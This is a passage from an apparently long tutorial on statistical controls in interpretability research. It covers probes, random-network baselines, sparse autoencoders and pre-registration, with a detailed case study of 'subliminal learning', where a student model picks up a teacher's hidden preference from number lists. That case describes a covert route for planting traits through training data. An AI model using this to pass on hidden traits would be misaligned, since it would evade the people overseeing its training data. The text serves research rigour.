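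They then averaged each model's answers over all orders, or over a large sample of orders where there were too many. The trend with model size disappeared. The answers of base models, which are trained only to predict text, had an entropy close to 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. Entropy varied more between questions for models trained further to follow instructions, but most of these models' answers were no closer to the census. GPT-4's answers came closest, but they were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

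This also undermines conclusions about whom the models represent. If a model splits its answers evenly, its distance from any human group depends only on how evenly that group splits. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models best matched lower-income people, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the same opinion surveys, these were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were closest to even, which explains the apparent match.

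Averaging over both orders can hide a bias towards one position. Suppose the researcher lists "carry on" as A and "stop" as B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.80. When she swaps them, A gets 0.70, so "carry on" gets 0.30. The average for "carry on" is 0.55, and the bias towards A is 0.25. A model that always chose A would average exactly 0.50 for each option, and so would a model that compared the options and rated them equally. An even average therefore can't show that a model has balanced views, because the model may not have used the content of the options at all.

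Later work supports the caution but adds problems that shuffling options doesn't solve. Wang and colleagues found that first-token choices often differ from written answers, and averaging over more option orders doesn't fix this. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes two alternatives: restricting the model to the listed options, or scoring the token after a fixed opening phrase. Earlier answers in a survey can also affect later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that such effects can come from internal mechanisms that differ between models, releases and system prompts. It recommends testing for them before using a model as a stand-in for survey respondents.

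### Control tasks for probes

A probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it fixed. "The" might always count as a verb. Nothing in the grammar predicts such labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as

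$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network could also learn nearly any arbitrary labelling. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's activations represent grammar.

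*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't resemble language, because it gives "love" only one label, though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48% on the control task, which by Hewitt and Liang's reasoning made it the least selective method in the study, but its other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations that identify a word already contain what is needed to look up its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly one can describe the labels using the activations, and reported that this needed less tuning of the probe.

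*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a model's activations encode a property. Even if they do, the model may not use that property to produce its output.

A shuffled-label control should also preserve the alternative explanation that the researcher wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. Shuffling all the labels would have destroyed this link between position and success, and a probe that detected only position would still have beaten the control. The study instead shuffled labels only among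 states at the same position, which preserved the link. All 50 of its main probes still did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Testing against random networks

In the previous section, a probe of a random BERT model beat guessing, which no correction for multiple tests would fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares trained networks with random ones:

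1. Run the whole analysis on the trained model and record a result, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Replace the model's weights with random ones, train a new probe and record its accuracy.
3. Repeat this with $B$ random models.
4. Calculate the p-value as for the control pairs, with $b$ as the number of random models that did at least as well.

Twenty random models are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048.

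The paper first applied the test to sentiment, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of the random models. A random network still gives the same word a consistent internal representation, so a probe can presumably learn that sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative.

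Given this result, the probe's better-than-chance accuracy isn't evidence that BERT learned something in training. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random models grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment or another kind of probe might detect it.

In the test on parts of speech, which used 500 sentences and another 100 random models, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Only those layers did significantly better than the random models, and by a much smaller margin than over a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer) and remains after passing through random layers.

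A third experiment separated the embeddings from the rest of the network. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia 160M. The 100 comparison models had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variation in location before the first layer, and still explained about 38% after all the random layers. Probes on the trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last layer their advantage was about 25 times the typical variation between random models. So the trained layers added geographical information that a probe could read, but a researcher who only compared the last layer with guessing would have credited them with much that was already in the embeddings.

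### Which random model to use

The geography experiment shows why the choice of random model matters. A fully random network tests whether training made any difference, while one that keeps the trained embeddings tests what the later layers added. The paper's other options include randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained version of the model, and rotating the activations at random. The choice depends on the claim being tested. Rotation is useful for claims about individual neurons because it mixes them together, but not for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights.

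These controls take little computing. None requires retraining an existing model, and some of the nulls need a single pass through the network or less.

A fully random network would be too weak a control for the researcher with the twelve scenes, because it would probably give " Yes" and " No" similar, tiny probabilities with or without the replacement sentence. If she thinks the preference came from chat-assistant training, she could run her prompts on the base model from before that training. A similar shift there would suggest that the pattern came from ordinary text.

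### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders can also extract convincing features from random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. A language model described when each feature was active, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated it.

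The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, while the smallest models showed a clearer gap. Scores were near chance only for another control, which gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so even a repeated word had no consistent representation.

When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature, they found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. A description such as "active on the word 'Tuesday'" is accurate for such a feature and easily scores well, but it reveals little about what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores fail to show that sparse autoencoders find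 something extra in trained models, not that they find nothing extra.

A researcher can also randomise the autoencoder and leave the language model alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to their starting values, and trained the rest. The restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72). On targeted edits to the model they scored 0.73 against 0.72. These scores depended little on the directions the autoencoder learned, just as the scores from the random Pythia models showed little dependence on what the language model learned.

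### When several explanations pass

Beating a null rules it out, but several incompatible explanations may beat it equally well. Statisticians call a question identifiable if enough data would single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many common questions about neural networks are not identifiable, and gives a minimal example.

A system takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if either part is 1, so it always equals X. A researcher looks for the part responsible by switching off everything else and checking whether the output is still right. "A alone" passes this test, and so do "B alone" and "A and B together". More data won't show which explanation is correct, because all three fit perfectly.

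Setting A to 1 while X is 0 does help. The output becomes 1, which rules out "B alone" because it predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves "A and B together". In a real network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

The twelve scenes pose a similar problem. Even if the shift toward " Yes" over " No" is larger than the shift for every control pair, it could still come from a preference, the deadline, or stock stories about replacement. Adding more control tokens would not separate these explanations. Removing "next week" would test the deadline explanation, since the shift should shrink if the deadline caused it.

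### Objections to the statistical approach

One of the five alternatives the paper considers is that better methods will fix these failures without a general statistical framework. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. That is a good reason to apply them consistently, but it doesn't show that researchers need the paper's formalism. The paper itself treats the notation as optional and calls for researchers to report nulls, uncertainty and scope.

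According to the paper, researchers who think a network carries out one true algorithm, and that their job is to find it, need identifiability more than anyone, because their evidence has to single out that algorithm. Other researchers' rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not settle the example with two copies, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple. Both are also wrong about what happens when someone intervenes on the other part.

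A more modest view treats explanations as descriptive statistics. The paper accepts this for claims about what a model does on given inputs, so the researcher could report her average of 0.40 as a description of twelve scenes. But a description can't establish that a component carries out a step or that the replacement caused the shift, because those claims are about what would happen if something changed.

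Engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful. The paper supports much of this view, but notes that a test of usefulness can also give a false positive if nobody compares the result with a null. For example, the restricted autoencoders did as well as trained ones on practical edits.

Researchers can still abuse the framework by choosing the question, the candidate explanations and the measure of fit so that a favourite explanation wins. The paper requires them only to report those choices, so that readers can treat them as assumptions. It exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them, studies of what users understand, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. The lack of a fixed distribution is a problem for the researcher with the twelve scenes, because she never defined the range of scenes they were meant to represent.

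## A case in full: animal tokens and number tokens

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's favourite animal by training only on lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. One early explanation was that animal tokens and number tokens are linked inside the model. Other researchers have tested that explanation on more animals, more numbers and other models, and their results support some parts of it better than others.

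### Learning a preference from numbers

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell the teacher in its system prompt that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
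4. Train the student on the remaining lists, without showing it the owl prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in several OpenAI models, and for a few animals in Qwen 2.5 7B. They also proved that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average. The proof helps explain why the preference transfers, but not what in the numbers carries it.

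*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B and confirmed the overall pattern, with slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes.

### The token entanglement hypothesis

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that "entangled" tokens explain the link. Because a model's tokens share a much smaller number of output dimensions, raising the probability of "owl" might also raise the probability of an unrelated token such as "087", and vice versa. A teacher that favors owls would then generate "087" slightly more often. A student trained on the teacher's lists would learn to give "087" a higher probability, which would also raise the probability of "owl".

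To find entangled numbers, the researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B that it loved owls and asked for its favourite animal. The most probable next token was "owl". They then looked further down the list of possible next tokens for the most probable numbers, which included "087".

Next, they reversed the direction by telling the model that it loved the number 087 and again asking for its favourite animal. The token "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most probable tokens. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Zur and colleagues called this subliminal prompting. It worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7 of the 18.

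They also checked the number lists that Cloud and colleagues had used for training. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's lists than in the other animals' lists. The method failed for some animals, such as elephants.

Finally, Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from writing improbable tokens. With GPT-4.1 nano, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28% when the teacher could only write tokens with a probability above 0.05. They concluded that improbable tokens contribute to subliminal learning but don't fully explain it.

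### What these tests left open

It would have been circular to choose "087" because it had a high probability after the owl prompt and then test it the same way. The reverse test avoids this by measuring the probability of "owl" after a prompt about 087. But a rise in that probability doesn't show that 087 has a special link to owls.

Telling a model that it loves a number might change its favourite animal, whichever number is used. If 22 and 24 also raised the probability of "cat" to 90%, 23 would not be special. The natural control is to run the same prompt with every other number and rank them all by the probability of "cat".

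The way of choosing numbers has a related weakness. The most probable number after the owl prompt may be one that is probable after most prompts. Choosing the number whose probability rose most would correct for this, but some number will always have the largest rise. If the owl prompt raised the logits of all numbers by roughly the same amount, the largest rise might come from small differences unrelated to owls. The comparison of training lists partly addresses this concern, because numbers that were common for every animal would not be more frequent in one animal's lists.

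Zur and colleagues also argued that subliminal prompting and subliminal learning share a cause because they succeed and fail for the same animals. Both worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions. However, some agreement would occur by chance. If one method works for 12 of 18 animals and the other for 7, and the two are unrelated, both would work for 4.7 animals and both would fail for 3.7 on average. Six examples of agreement are therefore weak evidence unless we also know how often the methods disagreed.

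Whether an animal preference transfers also depends on the training settings. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called "rank" determines how many are added. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues had used, and strongly at rank 64. An animal listed as a failure in one experiment may therefore be a success in another.

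The proposed mechanism also does not fully explain the reverse test. The shared output dimensions affect the tokens a model writes, but in the reverse test 087 is in the prompt, and the model reads it through its input embeddings, which in many models are a separate table of weights. Similar output rows for "owl" and "087" would explain why their probabilities as the next token rise together. A further step is needed to explain why reading one makes the model more likely to write the other.

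In a student poster, *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues prompted a model to love an entangled number, which raised the probability of the animal from 1% to 93%. When they wrote the number in Roman, Chinese and Thai numerals, the probabilities were 75%, 71% and 34%, respectively. These numerals use different tokens, so at least part of the effect seems to depend on the number itself and not on one particular token. They report that the effect only sometimes persists after such a change.

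### Fifty-six animals and the 78% claim

In the self-published blog post *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, Chauhan (2025) extended subliminal prompting to 56 animals and concluded that 78% of the effect was an artefact. Chauhan measured the effect as the ratio of an animal's probability with the number prompt to its probability without it. Rare animals start with tiny probabilities, so even a small increase gives them a very large ratio. The ratios ranged from 0.1 for dogs to 3,363 for hamsters.

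The 78% figure doesn't follow from the analysis. It seems to come from a regression that predicted the size of the effect from five factors, in which the coefficient for baseline frequency was −0.783. But a coefficient doesn't measure the share of variation a factor explains. All five factors together explained 73% of the variation, so frequency alone could not have explained 78%.

A later paper dropped the claim. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, presented results for 56 animals in Llama 3.2 1B. They defined the ratio for animal $a$ and number $n$ as

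$$\rho(a,n) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{"you love } n\text{"})}{P(a \mid \varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The ratio was above 1 for 52 of the 56 animals and above 10 for 35 of them.

These counts overstate how general the link is, because the researchers tried several numbers for each animal and reported the highest ratio. Even if every number were as likely to lower an animal's probability as to raise it, at least one of four independent tries would raise it 94% of the time. The empty prompt is also a poor baseline, because the number prompt adds both a number and a statement about love, and either might make a chat model more likely to name an animal. Chauhan and Shah acknowledge the baseline problem and suggest a neutral prompt such as "the number is n" as the decisive next test.

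Chauhan and Shah also tested whether Zur and colleagues had picked unusually good examples. They say the original study covered four animals, although the blog post by Zur and colleagues reports results for 18. The four did not stand out from the 56 in a permutation test (p = 0.21), but a test with only four animals could easily miss a moderate bias.

### A ratio that contains its own predictor

The paper's main correction concerns frequency. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is the log-probability after the number prompt minus the baseline log-probability, so regressing it on the baseline is circular, as Chauhan and Shah point out. Explaining the changes in the twelve scenes by their plain scores would be circular for the same reason. Suppose an animal's probability after the prompt were unrelated to its baseline, and the two log-probabilities had equal variance. The regression would still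 have a slope of −1, and the baseline would appear to explain half of the variation in the log ratio.

In the real data, the slope was −0.545 and the baseline explained 69.9% of the variation. The researchers then replaced the ratio with absolute lift, the probability after the prompt minus the baseline probability. The baseline explained only 9.3% of the variation in lift, and 41 of the 56 animals had a positive lift. They concluded that the frequency bias was largely an artefact of the ratio and that Zur and colleagues' geometric mechanism was "largely real". The blog had concluded nearly the opposite, that frequency inflated the effect and geometry played only a small part.

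Neither conclusion is secure. Chauhan and Shah mention another null, in which the prompt multiplies the probability of every rare token by the same factor. The slope would then be zero, so a slope of −0.545 would reflect a real tendency for rarer animals to gain more. The observed slope lies between the predictions of the two nulls.

Absolute lift can be misleading too. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a lift of about 0.01, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.25 has a lift of 0.05, even though the second token's logit changed far less. The choice between ratio and lift depends on whether the question is about the model's internal associations or about what it will write.

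Even if frequency explains little of the lift, it doesn't follow that geometry explains the rest. In the blog post, the similarity between the output rows of an animal and its number had a correlation of only 0.069 with the size of the effect, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

A comparison with the base model, from before chat training, also shows that geometry alone isn't enough to produce the effect. The two models' output rows were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.979, but the ratio was above 1 for 18 of 20 animals in the chat model and only 1 of 20 in the base model. Chauhan and Shah suggest that chat training may have activated the link, or that the base model may not treat "you love" as an instruction. They describe their evidence as suggestive because they didn't intervene on the model's internal workings.

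### Scoring every number

In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) avoided having to choose numbers by scoring all of them. Llama's vocabulary has a separate token for every string of one, two or three digits, or 1,110 in total (10 + 100 + 1,000). Velmurugan used these with 18 animals and removed none of the animals after seeing the results.

For each animal, he computed two scores for every number. The forward score was the log-probability of the number when the prompt said that the model loved the animal. The reverse score was the log-probability of the animal when the prompt said that the model loved the number. In both cases, the model was completing the sentence "My favorite animal is the". He then correlated the two scores across the 1,110 numbers:

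$$r_a = \text{corr}_n\{s(n \mid a),\, s(a \mid n)\}$$

If the owl prompt raised every number's score equally, the correlation would not change, because it depends only on whether the numbers that score higher in one direction also score higher in the other.

The average correlation was 0.109 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.085 in Llama 3.1 70B. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation, so how strongly an owl prompt promotes a number is a very poor predictor of how strongly that number promotes owls. A few pairs, such as 23 and cats in Qwen, may still be strongly linked, because a low average over all numbers doesn't rule them out. But such pairs would be exceptions, and a researcher who reported only them would mislead readers about the rest.

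Velmurugan also tested whether similar output rows predict the effect. For each animal, he measured how similar its output row is to each number's row, and correlated that similarity with the reverse score. As a control, he repeated this with the rows of the other 17 animals.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward score with reverse score | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Output-row similarity with reverse score | 0.188 | 0.108 |
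| The same, minus the average for the other 17 animals | 0.155 | 0.046 |

Most of the correlation with output rows was specific to the matching animal in the 8B model, but less than half was in the 70B model. The fall in the second row was statistically clear, with a 95% interval of −0.127 to −0.035 for the change. The fall in the first row was not, so the data don't show whether the link between animals and numbers weakens with size. But the output rows predict this link less well in the larger model, which is a problem for an explanation that relies on output rows alone.

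### A failed estimator and its replacement

Output rows are fixed, but the hidden vector changes as the model processes a prompt. To find out when that vector starts to determine the answer, Velmurugan copied it from the answer position in one number prompt (the donor) to the same position in another (the recipient). If the model then scored animals as it did for the donor's number, the copied vector controlled the answer.

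His first method of measuring this failed a permutation control, which paired recipients with the wrong donors. It failed because it used differences, and the recipient's score appeared in both the outcome and the donor measure. This is the same kind of error as regressing a ratio on its own denominator.

He replaced it with a regression that keeps the donor and recipient scores separate:

$$z_a(\text{patched}) = \alpha + \beta\, z_a(\text{donor}) + \gamma\, z_a(\text{recipient}) + \epsilon$$

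Here $z_a$ is the logit of the animal minus the average logit of the other animals, and $\beta$ measures how closely the result follows the donor. Velmurugan recorded the change in an amendment before collecting any data from the 70B model, and kept the failed method in the record. He describes the experiment as planned in advance and repaired during validation, and does not claim to have followed an unchanged preregistration.

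With the new method, the coefficients for shuffled donors stayed near zero. Halfway through the network, $\beta$ was 0.038 in the 8B model and 0.773 in the 70B model. Averaged over depth, the donor had more control in the larger model for all 18 animals. The hidden vector therefore determines the answer earlier, relative to network depth, in the larger model, even though the fixed output rows predict the answer less well there.

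### How averaging created a correlation

The Qwen3 models that Velmurugan tested split numbers into single digits, so "087" is three tokens. He scored each number by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and also by their per-token mean. The sign of the correlation depended on the choice:

| How the numbers were scored | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers only, sum | −0.050 | −0.048 |
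| All numbers, sum | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| All numbers, per-token mean | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| All numbers, per-token mean, controlling for width | −0.049 | −0.032 |

The per-token mean gave positive correlations in both models, but they came from differences between short and long numbers. A researcher who used only this measure might have concluded that the link between animals and numbers extends from Llama to Qwen.

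An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives one-, two- and three-digit numbers these average scores:

| Digits | Number score, sum | Number score, per-token mean | Animal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −6 | −5.0 |
| 2 | −8 | −4 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −9 | −3 | −4.0 |

Longer numbers have lower sums but higher per-token means, and they also happen to have higher animal scores. So as the animal score rises, the sum falls and the per-token mean rises.

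Now suppose that among numbers of the same length, those with higher scores go with slightly lower animal scores. Velmurugan explains the reversal with the law of total covariance, which separates the two effects:

$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \underbrace{E_w[\text{Cov}(X,Y \mid w)]}_{\text{within widths}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}_w(E[X \mid w],\, E[Y \mid w])}_{\text{between widths}}$$

Here $X$ is the number score, $Y$ is the animal score and $w$ is the width (the number of digits). If the three groups are equally large, the covariance between widths is 0.50 for the per-token mean. If the average covariance within widths is −0.03, the total covariance is 0.47. The overall relationship is strongly positive even though it is negative within every group.

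Velmurugan removed the differences between groups by standardising both scores within each width, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The positive correlations disappeared. Analysing only three-digit numbers gave nearly the same result.

This result rules out the apparent positive link in two small Qwen models. It doesn't show that splitting numbers into digits removes the link seen in Llama, because the models also differ in size, training and architecture.

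### Whether entangled tokens carry the preference

Everything since the 56 animals concerns prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights. Subliminal learning does change them, and a link found through prompting may play no part in it.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) tested the training explanation more directly in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. If particular numbers transmit the preference, shuffling the numbers in the lists should preserve it, and removing the entangled numbers should weaken it. If transfer depends on sampling improbable tokens, it should weaken when the teacher always writes its most probable token. They concluded that neither token entanglement nor the sampling of improbable tokens is necessary for transfer.

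Schrodi and colleagues' own explanation relies on divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different animal preferences would write different next tokens. These make up about 5% to 18% of the positions in a list. Students trained only on these positions still picked up the preference, while training only on the other positions transferred little or nothing. Training a single early layer was also enough to transfer the preference, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that concerns only the last step of the model.

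Later work supports the idea that a few positions matter most. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the probability of each token in a teacher's output with and without the teacher's preference. In outputs from a teacher that loved owls, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for about 67% of the total difference on average. The five largest values in any list account for more than their share, so the same calculation for two neutral prompts would be a useful control.

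Divergence tokens are compatible with entanglement. If the owl-loving teacher writes "087" where the others don't, that "087" is a divergence token by definition, but this doesn't explain why the teacher wrote it. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found evidence for both in Qwen 2.5 7B, after training that passed on a preference for certain answer letters. Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the effect to a quarter of its size, and the geometry of the output rows predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

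The best evidence that entangled output rows can carry a preference comes from Madl, whose student models learned to favour a token left out of their training signal. In one experiment, the omitted token was the name of a company or similar entity, and its average probability in the student rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its starting value. Madl then edited the token's output row to remove what it shared with the most similar rows. The preference almost disappeared, while random edits of the same size left it intact. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the edit removed the proposed cause.

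These students imitated the teacher's probabilities for many tokens, which provide more information than a list of written numbers. Madl found that entanglement had a causal effect when preferences were passed on through numbers, but not the dominant one. Other preferences don't seem to depend on output rows at all. A tendency to agree with the user, for example, transferred mainly through the rest of the network.

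### How fragile the transfer is

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning itself depends on details of the training. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the transfer was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. They therefore call the phenomenon an artefact of LoRA.

The system prompt also mattered. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, it named them in 50.4% when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. With "You are ChatGPT" as the system prompt in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9% at rank 8. Someone who tested only one of these prompts could have found anything from a very weak effect to a nearly complete one.

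The same study found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, the family in which Velmurugan measured a link between animals and numbers. This suggests the link isn't enough for transfer, at least with the usual training. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) produced subliminal learning in Llama 3 models after changing the training method, for example by using the same long system prompt for training and testing. The usual method may therefore be too weak to produce subliminal learning in models that are capable of it.

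Velmurugan also checked whether his measurements could predict which preferences transfer. Using published training results for 16 animals, he found a rank correlation of 0.562 between output-row similarity and transfer. After correction for multiple comparisons, this result was suggestive but did not meet the threshold he had set (q = 0.078). The donor measure had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of 0.111.

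### Where the claims stand

| Claim | Status | Check that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists can pass on an animal preference | Survived, but only under some conditions | The separate reproduction in Qwen, and the changes to LoRA rank and system prompt by Nief and colleagues |
| A prompt about a number can change the favourite animal | Survived, with an uncertain cause | Absolute lift for 56 animals, by Chauhan and Shah |
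| Animals and numbers are linked in both directions | Shrunk | Correlation over all 1,110 numbers, by Velmurugan |
| Similar output rows explain the prompting effect | Shrunk | The base model, and the control with 17 other animals |
| 78% of the prompting effect is frequency bias | Refuted | The regression's total explained variation, 73% |
| Per-token means show a positive link in Qwen3 | Refuted | Controlling for the number of digits |
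| Subliminal learning requires entangled tokens | Refuted in the settings tested | The tests of rival explanations by Schrodi and colleagues |
| Entangled output rows can carry a preference | Survived | Madl's edits to the output row |

The neutral prompt that Chauhan and Shah propose would help explain the second row. If "the number is 23" raised "cat" as much as "you love the number 23" does, the effect would not depend on telling the model what it loves. Running both prompts with every number would also show whether 23 has any special connection to cats.

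## Fixing the plan and confirming on new prompts

Several claims about animals and numbers shrank once someone scored every number instead of the most striking ones. A researcher can put her own finding through a similar check before she publishes it, by searching for patterns in one set of prompts and testing the best one in another:

1. Explore freely. Try any prompts, tokens and scores, and log each try with its date, model, exact prompt and result.
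2. Choose one hypothesis from what the search turned up.
3. Fix the plan. Write down the hypothesis, prompts, score and analysis, and deposit a dated copy in a public registry. This is pre-registration.
4. Run the test once, on held-out prompts that she set aside before the search. Prompts drawn later from a stated source also work, as long as nobody has run them.
5. Report the result, whatever it is, along with the log.

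Once the exploratory search is separate from the confirmatory test, the researcher no longer needs to know how many patterns she looked at, because her choice of " Yes" over " No" can't have depended on prompts she hadn't run. If the test's assumptions hold, it has a 5% chance of a false positive whether she tried three tokens beforehand or 50,000.

### Where the new prompts come from

Copies of the twelve old scenes with the names and places changed would share most of whatever caused the original shift, though they would be the quickest way to get 200 new scenes. If the differences for two copies of the same scene have a correlation of 0.8, then 200 copies of twelve scenes carry about as much information as 15 independent scenes. The copies would also repeat the accidents that drew her attention to the pattern.

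She needs a source she can state, such as a random sample from a public list of occupations, with one scene for each. The source defines the population her average describes, and the original twelve scenes had no defined population. It also stops her from writing, perhaps without noticing, the kind of scene she already knows will work.

An effect can change on new material even when the researchers are careful. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave language models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than the load at which it collapses. Claude Opus 5 rejected 10 of 20 impossible beams when it had to label its whole reply "solved" or "cannot solve", and 14 when it could label each answer separately. On new problems, separate labels again led to four more rejections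 for beams, but three fewer for spinning disks. The two other models tested on new problems did not improve. Neither gain for beams was statistically significant, and Yang and Wang concluded that separate labels are not a general remedy.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Suppose the test fails, so the researcher rewords the question and tests again on the same 200 scenes. Even if she never reads the scenes, she learns from each result which wording suits them. After ten rounds, she would have selected a wording for those scenes, just as she selected a token for the first twelve. Ten independent tests of null patterns, each at the 5% significance level, would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

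She can instead set aside several batches at the start and use a new one for each new hypothesis. If two batches test the same claim, she should use a threshold of 0.025 for each. Publishing the prompts can also make them less useful for testing, because later models may train on them. Yang and Wang kept back 76 problems that they have never run, to check for this.

### What to record in advance

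Vaccaro, who ran the anchoring experiment, proposes a template for registering experiments on language models. These are its main fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". For a commercial service, add the access date; for a downloaded model, add a code that identifies the file and any compression of the weights. |
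| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including system prompts and examples |
| Parameters | Sampling settings, random seeds, length and time limits, and the number of retries |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis |
| Primary outcome | The one measurement that decides the question. If a model grades the replies, add its version and instructions. |
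| Exclusions | Whether to drop, retry or count replies that are refusals or in the wrong format |
| Decision rule | The statistical test, and the threshold or minimum effect |
| Staged designs | Rules for adapting later stages, such as "if accuracy is above 90%, use harder questions from the backup set" |
| Deviations | Any later change to the plan, with the reason for it |

The model version matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Yang and Wang did not record dated versions. Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks in their main experiment and 13 of the same 18 nine days later, with the same prompt. The difference may be chance, but they can't rule out a change in the service, so they relied on comparisons between runs made at about the same time.

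Researchers would be most tempted to leave out the pilot history field. Vaccaro gives the example of someone who tries fifteen versions of a prompt and registers the last one. Prompts need development, so this isn't misconduct, but readers need to know that the registered version may have been chosen because it produced the expected pattern.

Researchers can change the plan if they disclose and justify the change. Velmurugan did this when he recorded his new estimator before collecting data from the larger model.

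The template covers experiments on what models write, so a study of token probabilities needs extra entries for the exact tokens (including any leading spaces), the formula for the score, and the control tokens. If the researcher writes only that she will "compare the probabilities of the answers", she can still pick whichever score gives the result she wants.

### A registration for the running example

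In the invented study, the replacement sentence raised " Yes" over " No" by only 0.07 more than the sentence about a newer model working alongside this one. That figure came from twelve scenes and one wording, so the true difference could be zero or well above 0.20. She could register a test of that difference as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | News that a newer model will replace this one raises " Yes" over " No" more than news that a newer model will work alongside it. |
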